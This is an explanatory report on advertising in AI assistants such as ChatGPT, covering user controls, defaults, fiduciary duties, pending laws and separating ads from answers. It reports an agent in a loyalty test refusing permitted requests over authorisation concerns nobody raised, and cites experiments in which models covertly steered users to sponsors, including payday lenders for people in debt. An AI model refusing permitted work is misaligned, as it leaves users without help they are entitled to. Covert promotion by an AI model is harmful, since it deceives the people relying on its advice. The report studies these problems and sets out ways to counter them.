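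It is much weaker evidence of whether ads influenced anyone's choices or whether the answers were independent. People can report a loss of trust only if they notice something wrong, and more than three-quarters of participants in Salvi and colleagues' persuasion group noticed no promotion. Participants in all the chat groups, including those whose model was secretly selling to them, rated the experience more highly than those who used the search page. An honest assistant and a biased one would probably both have done well in a trust survey.

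Testing the quality of the advice directly would be more informative than a trust score, because it could reveal a loss of quality that users had not noticed. OpenAI could show no ads to a random group of eligible users for a year, then compare what users with and without ads paid for similar products and how satisfied they were some months later. Independent experts could also judge the recommendations without knowing which group had received them.

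### Does self-interest restrain the company?

A company that wants to sell ads for years has a reason not to abuse its users now. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that people who find the ads unhelpful may come to ignore all of an assistant's recommendations, or stop using it. The best-known evidence comes from a Google paper, *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), in which Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang studied "ad blindness", the tendency of people who have seen poor ads to stop clicking on ads.

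The researchers had to separate what people learn about ads over time from the immediate effect of a change. If Google shows more ads, clicks change at once because the page is different. So the researchers compared people who had seen the changed pages for weeks with similar people who had only just started seeing them. Both groups now saw the same kind of page, so any difference in how often they clicked reflected what the first group had learned. People clicked less after experience with irrelevant ads or poor landing pages, and more after good ones.

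Suppose a company doubles its ads, and income rises by 60% in the first week. If users then learn to click on ads half as often, income falls to 1.6 × 0.5, or 80% of its original level. A two-week test might show only the gain. Google used its findings to give quality more weight in its ad auction and to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

This lesson should apply fairly well to the ads below ChatGPT's answers. The ads are labeled, users can judge the page an ad leads to, and OpenAI increasingly earns its money from clicks and sales. If the ads are poor, people will learn to skip them. The relevance weighting in the auction serves the same purpose as Google's quality scores, and the heavier penalty Microsoft applies to unwanted ads suggests Microsoft sees the same danger.

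But people learn only from disappointments they can recognise. They can tell when a meal kit is bad, but may be satisfied with a comfortable flight that cost twice as much as necessary. Learning also requires repetition. People use search every day, but may take out a mortgage only once or twice in their life. Ad blindness therefore protects users least from expensive, infrequent purchases, where bad advice can cost them most.

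If an assistant hid promotion inside its answers, users would have no label to learn to ignore. The company would hold back mainly for fear of discovery, since it could lose subscribers as well as advertising income. Suppose hidden promotion earned $1 per user each month, and exposure would cost the company $50 per user. The company could then expect to profit whenever the chance of exposure was below 2% a month. Memory could make hidden promotion more profitable still by making users slower to leave after a scandal.

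## Do user controls work?

Users who dislike what a service shows or remembers can use its controls instead of leaving. These are the settings, buttons and instructions people use to tell a system what to show, remember or stop doing. A control can fail because it has little effect, because few people use it, or because using it means giving up something else, and a better button solves only one of these problems.

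### YouTube's feedback buttons

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) tested YouTube's user controls in a study for Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to videos. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to groups that determined which of four real signals, such as "Dislike" or "Not interested", the button sent to YouTube. In a control group, the button did nothing. The researchers then checked how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

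YouTube's "Not interested" button prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations for similar videos. Even the most effective control, "Don't recommend channel", prevented fewer than half. A YouTube spokesperson told Gizmodo that the controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) found the same button far more effective in an audit with artificial accounts, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. In August 2022, they ran 139 accounts. Each watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as right-wing politics, then repeated a single action 40 times to get rid of the topic. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's videos from the homepage on average. The share of homepage videos attacking religion fell from 42% to 2%. The homepages of accounts that did nothing to remove the topic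 did not change significantly.

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Topic's share of homepage reduced by (Liu and colleagues) | American users who knew of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 35% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 51% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% or 45%, depending on which video | 94% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 56% |

The two studies measured different things, but differences in user behaviour probably explain much of the gap between their results. The artificial accounts pressed the button repeatedly on a single topic and watched nothing in between, while Mozilla's volunteers went on using YouTube normally. Someone who rejects one celebrity video on Monday and watches another on Tuesday gives the recommender conflicting evidence, and most of its evidence comes from viewing. The buttons can therefore work, but only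 for people who use them more persistently and consistently than most do.

The controls also worked only in some places, and none significantly reduced the topic's share of the recommendations beside a video. "Don't recommend channel" removed the blocked channels almost completely but left similar videos from other channels.

The last column of the table comes from Liu and colleagues' survey of American YouTube users, weighted to match the site's adult users. Nearly everyone knew about the dislike button, one of the weaker controls, but 44% had never heard of "Not interested". Among those who had heard of it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it. Lack of awareness therefore seems to limit the button's use more than lack of interest does.

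### Feeds without profiling

European law gives users a broader option than rejecting videos one at a time. Under Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines must offer at least one version of their recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that the rule covers how platforms select ads as well as posts. On that reading, if regulators classed an assistant as a very large platform or search engine, its users would have a legal right to an option that selects ads without profiling them.

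A right to switch doesn't ensure that switching is easy. In April 2025 Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil-rights organisation, and other groups alleged in a complaint to Ireland's media regulator that Facebook and Instagram were breaking the Article 38 rule and related rules on accessible choices and manipulative design. *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms*, a guide from the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, gives LinkedIn full marks for usability because people can choose a chronological feed temporarily or permanently. On TikTok they have to find the switch in a settings submenu.

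People v. Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender* reports a 2024 YouGov survey of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland. In the survey, 61% wanted platforms to stop profiling people by default, and 9% opposed the idea. Campaigners commissioned the poll, which measured opinion rather than behaviour.

There are far fewer figures on what people choose. About a quarter of the American X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were already using the chronological feed, which suggests a sizeable minority will use an alternative. But the participants had volunteered for a study, and the figure may not apply to a platform that hides the option in a menu.

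Users who switch to a feed with less profiling may also have to accept a worse one. Meta's chronological feeds, for instance, showed people more content from untrustworthy sources. But a platform could in principle build a good feed without profiling, for example by using quality scores.

### What ChatGPT's settings change

ChatGPT has more controls than most feeds, partly because it has both ads and memory to control. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* and its help pages on memory describe the main ones as they stood in late 2026:

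| Control | What it does | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Hide or report an ad | Removes that ad | Other ads |
| Delete ads data | Clears the user's ad history and ad topics | Chats and memories |
| Turn off ad personalisation | Stops ads drawing on other chats, ad history and topics | Ads matched to the current chat |
| Turn off "Past chats and memory" for ads | Stops ads drawing on remembered information | Ads matched to the current chat and, if personalisation is on, to ad history |
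| Turn off memory | Stops ChatGPT personalising answers from memory | The past chats themselves |
| Start a temporary chat | Prevents ads and new memories | Use of existing memories, unless the user picks "Unpersonalized" |
| Go ad-free on the Free plan | Removes all ads | Fewer messages and no access to some tools |

A user can also open "About this ad" to see why an ad appeared, or share the ad with ChatGPT and ask about it. ChatGPT otherwise doesn't have access to the ads.

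If they work as OpenAI describes, most of these settings have a definite effect, unlike YouTube's buttons. A switch that removes past chats from ad selection does so regardless of how a recommender interprets the user's choice. But it is hard to know which switch does what. Someone who turns off ad personalisation may be surprised to see a mattress ad after asking about mattresses, but OpenAI can select that ad using only the current conversation.

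OpenAI says that removing a single fact from ChatGPT's memory requires deleting both the saved memory and the chat where the user first mentioned the fact, then checking the memory summary, archived chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. An easier option, "Don't mention this again", reduces references to the fact without deleting its source. A user who stops seeing mentions of an old illness could reasonably but wrongly conclude that ChatGPT no longer has a record of it.

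Temporary chats originally didn't use memory. Since late August 2026, users have been able to choose between a personalised and an unpersonalised version, but only before sending the first message. OpenAI may keep a copy of either kind of chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

Turning off ads is the control with the most obvious drawback, because Free users who do so get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation and deep research. It takes five steps in the settings to turn ads off but can take only one to turn them back on, since users who reach the lower message limit may see a banner with a "Show ads" button. Go subscribers pay and still see ads. To avoid them, they must move to a more expensive plan or return to Free and accept the limits of using it without ads.

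Whether this is a fair exchange depends on how tight the message limits are, and OpenAI's help page doesn't give a number. Still, few social networks let people avoid ads without paying. But a person who keeps the ads may do so because they need the extra messages, so their choice is weak evidence that they are happy to see advertising.

### Defaults by region

If few people change a setting, the default matters more than whether the setting exists, and ChatGPT's defaults depend on where the user lives. When OpenAI extended memory of past chats to free users in June 2025, it switched the feature on automatically for anyone who already had memory enabled. But users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Britain and Switzerland saw a prompt first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer-term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025).

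Advertising follows a similar division. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which also covers Britain and Switzerland, states that the company personalises ads only with the user's consent. Without consent, ads can draw on the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. When OpenAI introduced ads in the European Economic Area and Switzerland in August 2026, it did not offer personalised ads there. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* interprets this as a sequence, with generic ads first and a request for consent later.

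OpenAI's help page doesn't specify whether personalisation starts on or off in the United States, though its screenshot shows both ad switches turned on. A separate setting, which gives some idea of the company's approach to defaults, lets OpenAI share data such as cookie identifiers and email addresses with advertising partners to promote its own products on sites such as Instagram. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reports that WIRED found this setting switched on in two free accounts but not for paying users. OpenAI says the data don't include chats.

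It is unclear how often people change these settings. In March 2026 OpenAI reported "low dismissal rates" for ads but gave no figure. People may have found the ads acceptable, or may have scrolled past them without opening a menu. For memory, the best clue comes from Dash and colleagues, who found that only 4% of stored entries followed an explicit request. Most of those users seem to have let ChatGPT decide what to remember, though the finding doesn't show how many had looked at the settings.

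OpenAI could find out how much defaults matter by comparing the share of users with personalised ads in countries where it asks for consent and countries where it doesn't. A large difference would mean that many people keep the default setting. They may still use a control if someone presents it well, as most participants in the 2020 experiment on digital addiction did when researchers guided them through setting limits.

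### Telling the assistant what to do

Users can also give an assistant written instructions, which a conventional feed doesn't allow. They can correct ChatGPT's memory summary in ordinary language and say which topics ChatGPT should bring up and when. A user could write "don't mention my divorce unless I do", which no combination of YouTube's buttons can express. Lazar and colleagues have proposed an agent that would let people direct their feeds in the same way.

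OpenAI's own tests and Yang's experiments showed that the assistant doesn't always comply with users' instructions. Still, it can act on the meaning of a sentence, whereas a recommender has to infer what a single button press meant.

Maier and colleagues measured how well such instructions counter sponsorship. They used Wu and colleagues' flight-booking test and added to the user's message one of four requests of at most 30 tokens (roughly 20 words).

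| Request added by the user | Sponsored recommendations, ten open models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

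The comparison table also worked better than an instruction from the site. When the site told GPT-4o to consider only the customer's interests, its rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26%. The rate fell to zero in 100 trials when the user asked for the table. For the open models, the choice of judge model barely changed the result with the table, though it did change the original rate of sponsored recommendations.

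The request worked partly because of its wording. It asked for the cheapest acceptable flight as well as a table, and the sponsored flight was never the cheapest, so the experiment can't show how much the table helped by itself. Travellers could also ask for the cheapest acceptable flight in real life, but price alone is a poor way to choose a therapist or a pension. The model also had only two flights to list. An assistant that searches for products itself could leave the best one out of a table that looks neutral.

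A bigger limitation is that the user has to suspect a problem, and most people who talked to Salvi and colleagues' persuasive model did not notice any promotion. If one user in twenty added the request for a table, the open models' average rate of sponsored recommendations would fall only from 46.9% to about 44.6%.

Maier and colleagues conclude that teaching people to ask for comparisons would be far cheaper than retraining every assistant. They may be right about the cost, but the YouTube survey is discouraging, since 44% of users didn't know about a button on the site itself. A request for comparisons is even harder to discover, because nothing on the screen suggests typing one. ChatGPT's custom instructions could help, since a user could write the request there once instead of remembering it before every purchase, although Maier and colleagues didn't test this.

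The request would not protect everyone, either. Maier and colleagues tested it only on flights. The models promoted payday lenders to people in financial distress in nearly every trial, and the researchers argue that neither user education nor price-comparison sites would help these people. Someone who urgently needs money can't easily shop around, and a neutral table of three payday lenders would leave out the option of not borrowing. The researchers see safety training by the developer as the only available protection in such cases.

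Instructions to ChatGPT also can't control its ads, because the model that writes the answers doesn't choose the ads. A user who wants to stop seeing ads for loans has to use the ad settings instead of telling ChatGPT. The lessons from feeds about obscure settings, defaults and what users give up by opting out therefore apply to the ads with little change. YouTube's weak buttons are a poor guide to how well users can control the answers, though, since a well-chosen sentence can have a very large effect on them.

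The company could have its assistant compare the options before recommending any product, so users wouldn't need to know that sentence. This should cost the company little if its answers are already independent of advertisers. But a company that sells placement inside its answers would be giving up most of what its sponsors pay for, so it has little reason to do this unless someone requires it.

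## Would a legal duty of loyalty protect users?

The law already requires some advisers, called fiduciaries, to put their clients' interests ahead of their own. Doctors, lawyers and many financial advisers are fiduciaries because their clients rely on expertise they can't check. An assistant's user is often in a similar position. Someone who asks for help with debts can't see why the assistant suggested a particular loan, or whether the lender paid for the suggestion.

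### What a fiduciary owes

Fiduciaries typically owe duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. Loyalty means acting in the interest of the person they serve and not profiting from betraying that interest. Care means doing the work competently, and confidentiality means protecting what that person reveals. A financial adviser who recommends a bad fund after sloppy research breaches the duty of care, while one who recommends a fund for a secret commission breaches the duty of loyalty, even if the fund does well.

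A client may not have to prove any loss to show a breach of loyalty. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, that a lawyer who trades shares using a client's information commits a breach whether or not the client is harmed. The same rule would help an assistant's users, who can seldom show how a slightly worse recommendation harmed them.

The law bans the most serious conflicts of interest, such as a lawyer representing both sides in a lawsuit. It permits others if the client knows and agrees, as when an American investment adviser discloses a commission. It also makes firms manage some conflicts internally. A bank, for instance, must keep its share analysts independent of colleagues who sell services to the companies the analysts cover.

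### Extending the duties to technology companies

Balkin (2015), a law professor at Yale, argued that many online services should count as "information fiduciaries" because their users, like a doctor's patients, don't know enough to monitor them, yet the companies encourage users to trust them. The companies would owe users all three duties, and so would anyone who received the data from them.

The duty of loyalty set out in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2022) would bar a company from designing products or processing data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust it. The duty would arise when a company invites trust, controls a person's data and online experience, and the person exposes their vulnerabilities in the belief that the company won't harm them.

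Richards and Hartzog chose the phrase "best interests" deliberately. A lawyer generally has to follow a client's wishes, even mistaken ones, but a teenage orphan's trustee can refuse to buy a sports car and pay for an education instead. They prefer the trustee's standard because most consumers have much less knowledge and power than the platforms.

That standard requires someone to decide what a user's interests are, and Carroll and colleagues' examples showed how hard this is when a system can change what the user wants. A ban on self-dealing avoids much of this difficulty because a court can ask whether a payment influenced the advice without deciding how the user ought to live.

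### Can a company be loyal to users and shareholders?

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, applied Balkin's proposal to Facebook. Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. Since only advertisers pay, Facebook has little economic reason to put users first. Khan and Pozen saw no way to resolve the conflict in users' favour without dismantling advertising based on people's behaviour, a step Balkin had ruled out. They feared that a weak duty would leave the business model intact, make the company look trustworthy and reduce the pressure for stronger measures.

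In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch (2021) replied that corporate law requires directors to obey other laws, so a legal duty to users would limit how the company could pursue profit. Goldman Sachs and the asset manager BlackRock often act as fiduciaries for their customers while their directors owe loyalty to shareholders. Tuch argued that a company's strong temptation to exploit its customers is often the reason to impose a duty.

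These examples show that the two duties can legally coexist, but not that customers always receive loyal service. Both firms' customers also pay fees, unlike Facebook's users. Tuch accepts that a strict duty might cut off some of a technology company's income, and thinks this could be desirable. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether lawmakers would impose a duty strict enough to matter.

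While advertising remains a small part of its revenue, OpenAI could afford to comply with a strict duty of loyalty more easily than Facebook could. If that share grows, complying will cost OpenAI more, and the company will have more reason to oppose the law.

### Does an assistant fit the analogy better?

Khan and Pozen also objected that Facebook gives its users access to a network, not expert judgment about their circumstances. Doctors need sensitive information to do their work, whereas Facebook collects it as a condition of use. This objection is much weaker for assistants, because they respond to the problem each user describes and can't give useful advice on someone's debts without details of them.

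Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes designing conversational agents as fiduciaries. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, is more cautious, because people may reasonably expect less of a "doctor bot" than of a doctor. On this view, the duty depends on how a company markets and designs its system, how the system presents itself and how much users rely on it. An AI can even create the duty through what it says and the trust it builds, so a chatbot that promised to look after someone's money might create obligations that its maker never intended.

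The analogy is still limited because the same assistant that discusses a user's debts also writes limericks and fixes spreadsheets, and it would be hard to say what loyalty requires in all these tasks. Genasci Smith and colleagues suggest a narrower duty that would apply only when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions) acts with authority the user has delegated. This duty would start in fields such as health and finance.

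That limit makes the duty clearer but could exclude ordinary advice. A person who reads a recommendation in ChatGPT and then applies to the lender themselves has arguably not delegated anything to it. This may be the proposal's most important gap for ad-funded assistants.

Legislators would probably have to create the duty. Genasci Smith and colleagues think judges are unlikely to extend existing agency law to AI developers. The LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* reported that no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary.

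### A user in debt and a lender who pays

Suppose a user asks an assistant how to find $400 for rent by Friday, and a payday lender sponsors the assistant. The lender charges $60 for a two-week loan, an annual rate of about 390%, while the landlord might accept instalments at no charge. In tests with similar sponsors, most models promoted them in nearly every trial.

A loyal assistant would suggest asking the landlord, and would treat the loan as if the lender had paid nothing. It wouldn't have to hide the loan. If the user would otherwise be evicted and had no cheaper source of money, paying $60 might be the least bad option.

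Genasci Smith and colleagues propose four obligations for the companies behind AI agents. In this case, the company would have to:

1. Tell the user about its commercial relationship with the lender.
2. Prevent the agent from steering the user to the lender in a way that materially undermines the user's interests.
3. Use what it learns about the debts only to help the user, unless the user gives informed consent to other uses, such as advertising.
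4. Get the user's express approval before the agent applies for the loan.

The second obligation would probably help most. Disclosure did little to make the bookseller less persuasive in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, and a person who urgently needs money may agree to almost anything.

Two bills in the US Congress go further on consent. Senator Mark Warner published a draft of one of them, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, in June. It covers agents that a user authorises to deal with large online platforms. The bill would prohibit these agents from benefiting themselves to the user's detriment, causing reasonably foreseeable harm or using the user's data for advertising, and users could not waive these protections. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) calls this a duty of loyalty.

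The *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), Representative Valerie Foushee's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar chatbot providers from using a person's chats to decide whether to show an ad, what to advertise or how to present it. It doesn't impose a general duty of loyalty. An "ad" includes any paid statement promoting a product, so the ban would cover sponsored recommendations inside an answer.

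| What happens | Richards and Hartzog's duty | AI AGENT Act draft | People-First Chatbot Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer favours the lender because it paid | Breach | Breach by a covered agent; an assistant that only gives advice may not be covered | Breach if the company used the chat to choose the promotion |
| A labelled ad for the lender appears because the user mentioned debts | Probably a breach, since it exploits a vulnerability | Breach by a covered agent | Breach |
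| A labelled ad for the lender appears to everyone | Depends on whether showing it conflicts with users' interests | Not a misuse of the user's data | Allowed by the advertising rules |

Foushee's bill would outlaw ChatGPT's present method of choosing ads, including matching ads to the current conversation. A company could comply by showing everyone the same ads, but it would probably earn much less from them.

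### Proving a breach

The debtor sees only one answer, and would have to show that the lender's payment changed it. Sometimes a document would be enough to show this. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the models' instructions named the sponsors. A court could order a company to hand over such instructions.

If the bias came from training, there might be no such document. Investigators could instead compare answers with and without the sponsorship, as auditors could do for ChatGPT's ads. If the lender appeared in 90% of answers with sponsorship and 10% without, twenty answers of each kind would be more than enough to detect the difference. But investigators would need a version of the system without the sponsorship, and the company controls access to it.

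Richards and Hartzog suggest that the law could presume certain practices disloyal unless the company proves otherwise. For example, a court could presume that a paid recommendation to someone in financial distress was disloyal. The company, which has the records and can run the experiment, would then have to produce the evidence.

Few users would sue over $60, even with good evidence. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that enforcement can't rely on private lawsuits alone, because breaches are usually invisible and individual losses are small. Suppose the company earns $20 for each borrower it sends to the lender. If its only penalty is repaying the $60 fee to borrowers who win in court, the practice remains profitable until a third of all the borrowers it sends win.

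Under Foushee's bill, a user could receive up to $10,000 for each violation of the advertising rules. If courts awarded the maximum, the practice would become unprofitable once one in 500 affected users won, even before legal costs. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, could also sue. Warner's draft would have the FTC enforce the law and would count each affected user as a separate violation when calculating fines.

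### Tests for a loyal AI

Before anyone sued, a company would also want to know whether its assistant was loyal. Aguirre and co-authors, who introduced the idea of "AI loyalty" in 2020, consider a system more loyal the more its designers minimise conflicts of interest, disclose those that remain and give priority to users.

Benthall and Shekman's *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) turns the legal duties into a procedure. The designer identifies the context and the people the system serves, works out their interests, then checks the system for loyalty and care. For the debtor, the context is financial advice, the person served is the borrower rather than the lender, and the main interest is keeping their home at the lowest cost.

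Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* tests an agent on 47 scenarios, using duties written into a contract. One problem it found was that the agent sometimes refused requests it had permission to carry out, citing concerns about authorisation that the scenario didn't raise. An assistant that refuses to discuss loans would avoid favouring a sponsor but wouldn't help a user who needs money for rent, so a test of loyalty also has to measure whether the user gets help.

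According to the project, its pass rates apply only to those 47 scenarios. It also tested a stand-in rather than a finished product. A regulator could use such a test to find obvious failures, but not to certify an assistant whose behavior varies with what it remembers about each user.

### Who else learns about the debts

The duty of confidentiality would affect more companies than the duty of loyalty, because many chatbots without sponsors still send data to outside companies. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (*Tracking Conversations*, 2026) recorded the web traffic of 20 popular chatbots while asking each for a "pregnancy test near me". Seventeen shared information with at least one outside company, and 15 sent out the conversation's web address or identifier.

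Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable text from both users' questions and the answers to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay what visitors did. ChatGPT sent out a conversation identifier, but the researchers did not find it sending users' questions to outsiders. This fits OpenAI's promise not to give people's chats to advertisers.

Claude shared data with an outside company even though it has no ads. Its website put a keyword from the question in the page title, and the customer-support tool Intercom collected it. Gemini and Meta AI contacted no outside companies, but Google and Meta run large advertising businesses themselves. Counting third parties is therefore a poor way to learn what happens to a conversation inside the company that receives it.

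The researchers used only one question, in a browser without built-in tracking protection, and found much less sharing in private modes. Some sharing is also compatible with confidentiality. A doctor may send a blood sample to a laboratory, which must protect the patient's information too. Under the fiduciary model, companies that receive chat data would have the same obligation.

Foushee's bill would bar providers from telling users that their chats are confidential, or from implying that an answer is equivalent to one from a licensed professional or a certified financial fiduciary. Unlike fiduciary law, which is meant to make people's trust justified, this rule is meant to stop companies from inviting trust they may not deserve.

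### What lawmakers have passed

American states have passed many chatbot laws, mostly to protect children and people in crisis. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists the laws' common themes as disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, protection of minors, procedures for crises, and bans on posing as a licensed professional. The common themes did not include a general duty of loyalty.

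Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* listed more than 80 state bills and laws in May 2026 and labelled only one, North Carolina's S 624, as a duty of loyalty. The list focuses on children, so it could have missed bills about adults. According to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)*, the bill would prohibit data use and chatbot design that significantly conflict with the best interests of "trusting parties", the term Richards and Hartzog use. The bill also covers emotional dependence, so it could apply to an assistant that encouraged attachment without selling anything.

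| Measure | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act, US Senate | Fiduciary-style duties for agents acting on users' behalf | Introduced July 2026; in committee |
| People-First Chatbot Act, US House | No ads based on chats; users can sue | Proposed July 2026 |
| North Carolina S 624 | Duty of loyalty for chatbot platforms | Introduced 2025; not passed by May 2026 |
| North Carolina H 301, proposed amendment | Duty of loyalty for chatbots | Put forward in 2026 |
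| California SB 1119 | Protections for minors | Signed September 2026 |
| New York S 9051B | Bans 12 categories of unsafe features for minors | Signed; in force January 2027 |
| Washington's chatbot law | Rules for companion chatbots; users can sue | Signed; in force January 2027 |

Warner's bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The firm expects that the bill's duties could push companies from advertising towards subscriptions. Both federal bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them, though their sponsors could reintroduce them. The North Carolina amendment appears in the General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026).

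Some of the new state laws may have effects beyond the groups they protect. According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), California's law requires companies to determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. New York will require providers to verify ages, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that Washington's law could cover many ordinary customer-service bots if they try to build a relationship with customers. None of these provisions would stop an assistant from favouring a lender when it advises an adult.

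The European Union relies on specific prohibitions instead of a general duty of loyalty. Its AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that pushed debtors towards ruinous loans might break this rule, but a regulator would have to show that such harm was likely. A duty of loyalty often requires no proof of harm. The Digital Markets Act stops designated platforms from favouring their own products. That ban would not obviously apply when a payday lender pays a platform to promote its loans, because the lender is a separate company.

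### The companies' own rules

AI companies have also written rules resembling a duty of loyalty. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, said the models should not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself or encourage emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should not flatter people or try to increase engagement for its own sake. It also says Claude should encourage only reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and should place no intrinsic value on Anthropic's commercial success.

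These rules are stricter about engagement than most of the new laws. They directly address the gap between engagement and wellbeing, and a developer can train a model to follow them in every conversation, including those no court will ever examine.

But the rules apply to models, and much of the conflict of interest arises elsewhere. The Model Spec doesn't govern the auction that selects ChatGPT's ads, or managers' targets for daily users. A business that builds a product on an OpenAI model can also give it commercial goals of its own, as Wu and colleagues did with their flight-booking site. Under Anthropic's constitution, however, businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it does but may not turn it against its users.

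Anthropic's promises about its own product cover more of the business. According to Qiu and Mei, these promises rule out sponsored links beside Claude's conversations and product placements the user did not ask for, as well as advertisers' influence on answers.

A company can generally rewrite such rules when its interests change. Until it does, the FTC could treat a broken public promise as deceptive, and Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the agency has already acted against companies for false claims about their AI products. The FTC would therefore have a case if OpenAI secretly let sponsors influence ChatGPT's answers while still promising answer independence. The case would be much weaker if OpenAI withdrew the promise first. A company that wanted users to be able to rely on its promise could put it in its contract with them, agree not to change it without their consent, and let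 an outside auditor check the answers.

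## Would separating assistants from advertising revenue protect users?

A company that sells ads and promises independent answers has to keep turning down money that sponsors would pay to influence those answers. Structural separation reduces the temptation to take the money by keeping the assistant and advertising in different systems, units or companies.

Google's founders criticised ad-funded search two years before the company began selling search ads. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page wrote that they expected ad-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". The top result for "cellular phone" on their prototype was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they doubted that a company selling phone ads could justify such a result to its advertisers.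 They also warned that slight favouritism towards friendly companies would be very hard to detect.

Companies and lawmakers can separate the two businesses to different degrees. The table lists six, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form of separation | What it blocks | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Technical barrier between ads and answers | Sponsors' influence on the answer | Decisions about length of use, topics and memory |
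| Separate staff and targets | Pressure from ad sales on the people who design the assistant | A shared owner, and growth targets that also raise ad income |
| Ad-free paid plan | Ads, for people who pay | Ads for everyone else, in a product designed for both groups |
| Company without ads | The motive to please advertisers | The motive to keep subscribers attached; the option of adding ads later |
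| Tax on digital advertising | Some or all of the extra profit from ads | Everything, if the tax is too low |
| Legal ban or break-up | Ad income (ban) or joint ownership (break-up) | Sales commissions; ad contracts between separate companies |

### Keeping ads out of the answer

ChatGPT already has a technical barrier between its ads and its answers. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that ad selection runs separately from the system that writes replies, so a delay in the ad service doesn't hold up an answer. A reply that doesn't wait for the ad system can't depend on which ad wins. The model's training or instructions could still lead it to favour advertisers, so the barrier has to cover those too.

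This is the easiest form of separation, and it prevents assistants from selling products inside their answers, which worked very well in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment.

But a company can raise its ad income without letting sponsors influence the answers. Suppose it tests a version of its assistant that ends every reply with a follow-up question. If free users send 10% more messages and see the same number of ads per message, ad income rises by about 10%. The company could also encourage conversations about shopping, or have the assistant remember more about what people plan to buy. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* makes a similar argument against ads that appear separately from the answers. Such ads would still reward the company for getting people to stay longer and return more often, although the most useful conversation may be a short one.

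Separate staff and targets would deal with part of this problem. A company could hide ad revenue from the people who design the assistant and judge their work by whether users got what they asked for. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised not to optimise for time spent and to put users' trust ahead of revenue. But a target for daily users can have much the same effect as one for time spent, because people who come back every day see more ads even if their visits are short. Someone at the top of the company is also responsible for both the assistant and the advertising. Separate targets are probably a useful safeguard while ads bring in little money, but would protect users much less if ads came to provide most of the company's revenue.

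### Will the barrier last?

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had helped shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned on the day ChatGPT's ads began. She explained her decision in a New York Times essay, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*. Hitzig does not consider ads immoral, and she expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles. She feared later ones would not, because growing ad income would give the company strong reasons to override its own rules.

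Her main evidence is Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and a vote on changes to its policies, then abolished the votes. Facebook also presented a set of privacy changes as giving people more control, but the Federal Trade Commission found that they had made private information public. This is a reason to doubt voluntary promises in general, but Facebook's promises were about privacy and governance, not about keeping advertisers from influencing what people saw.

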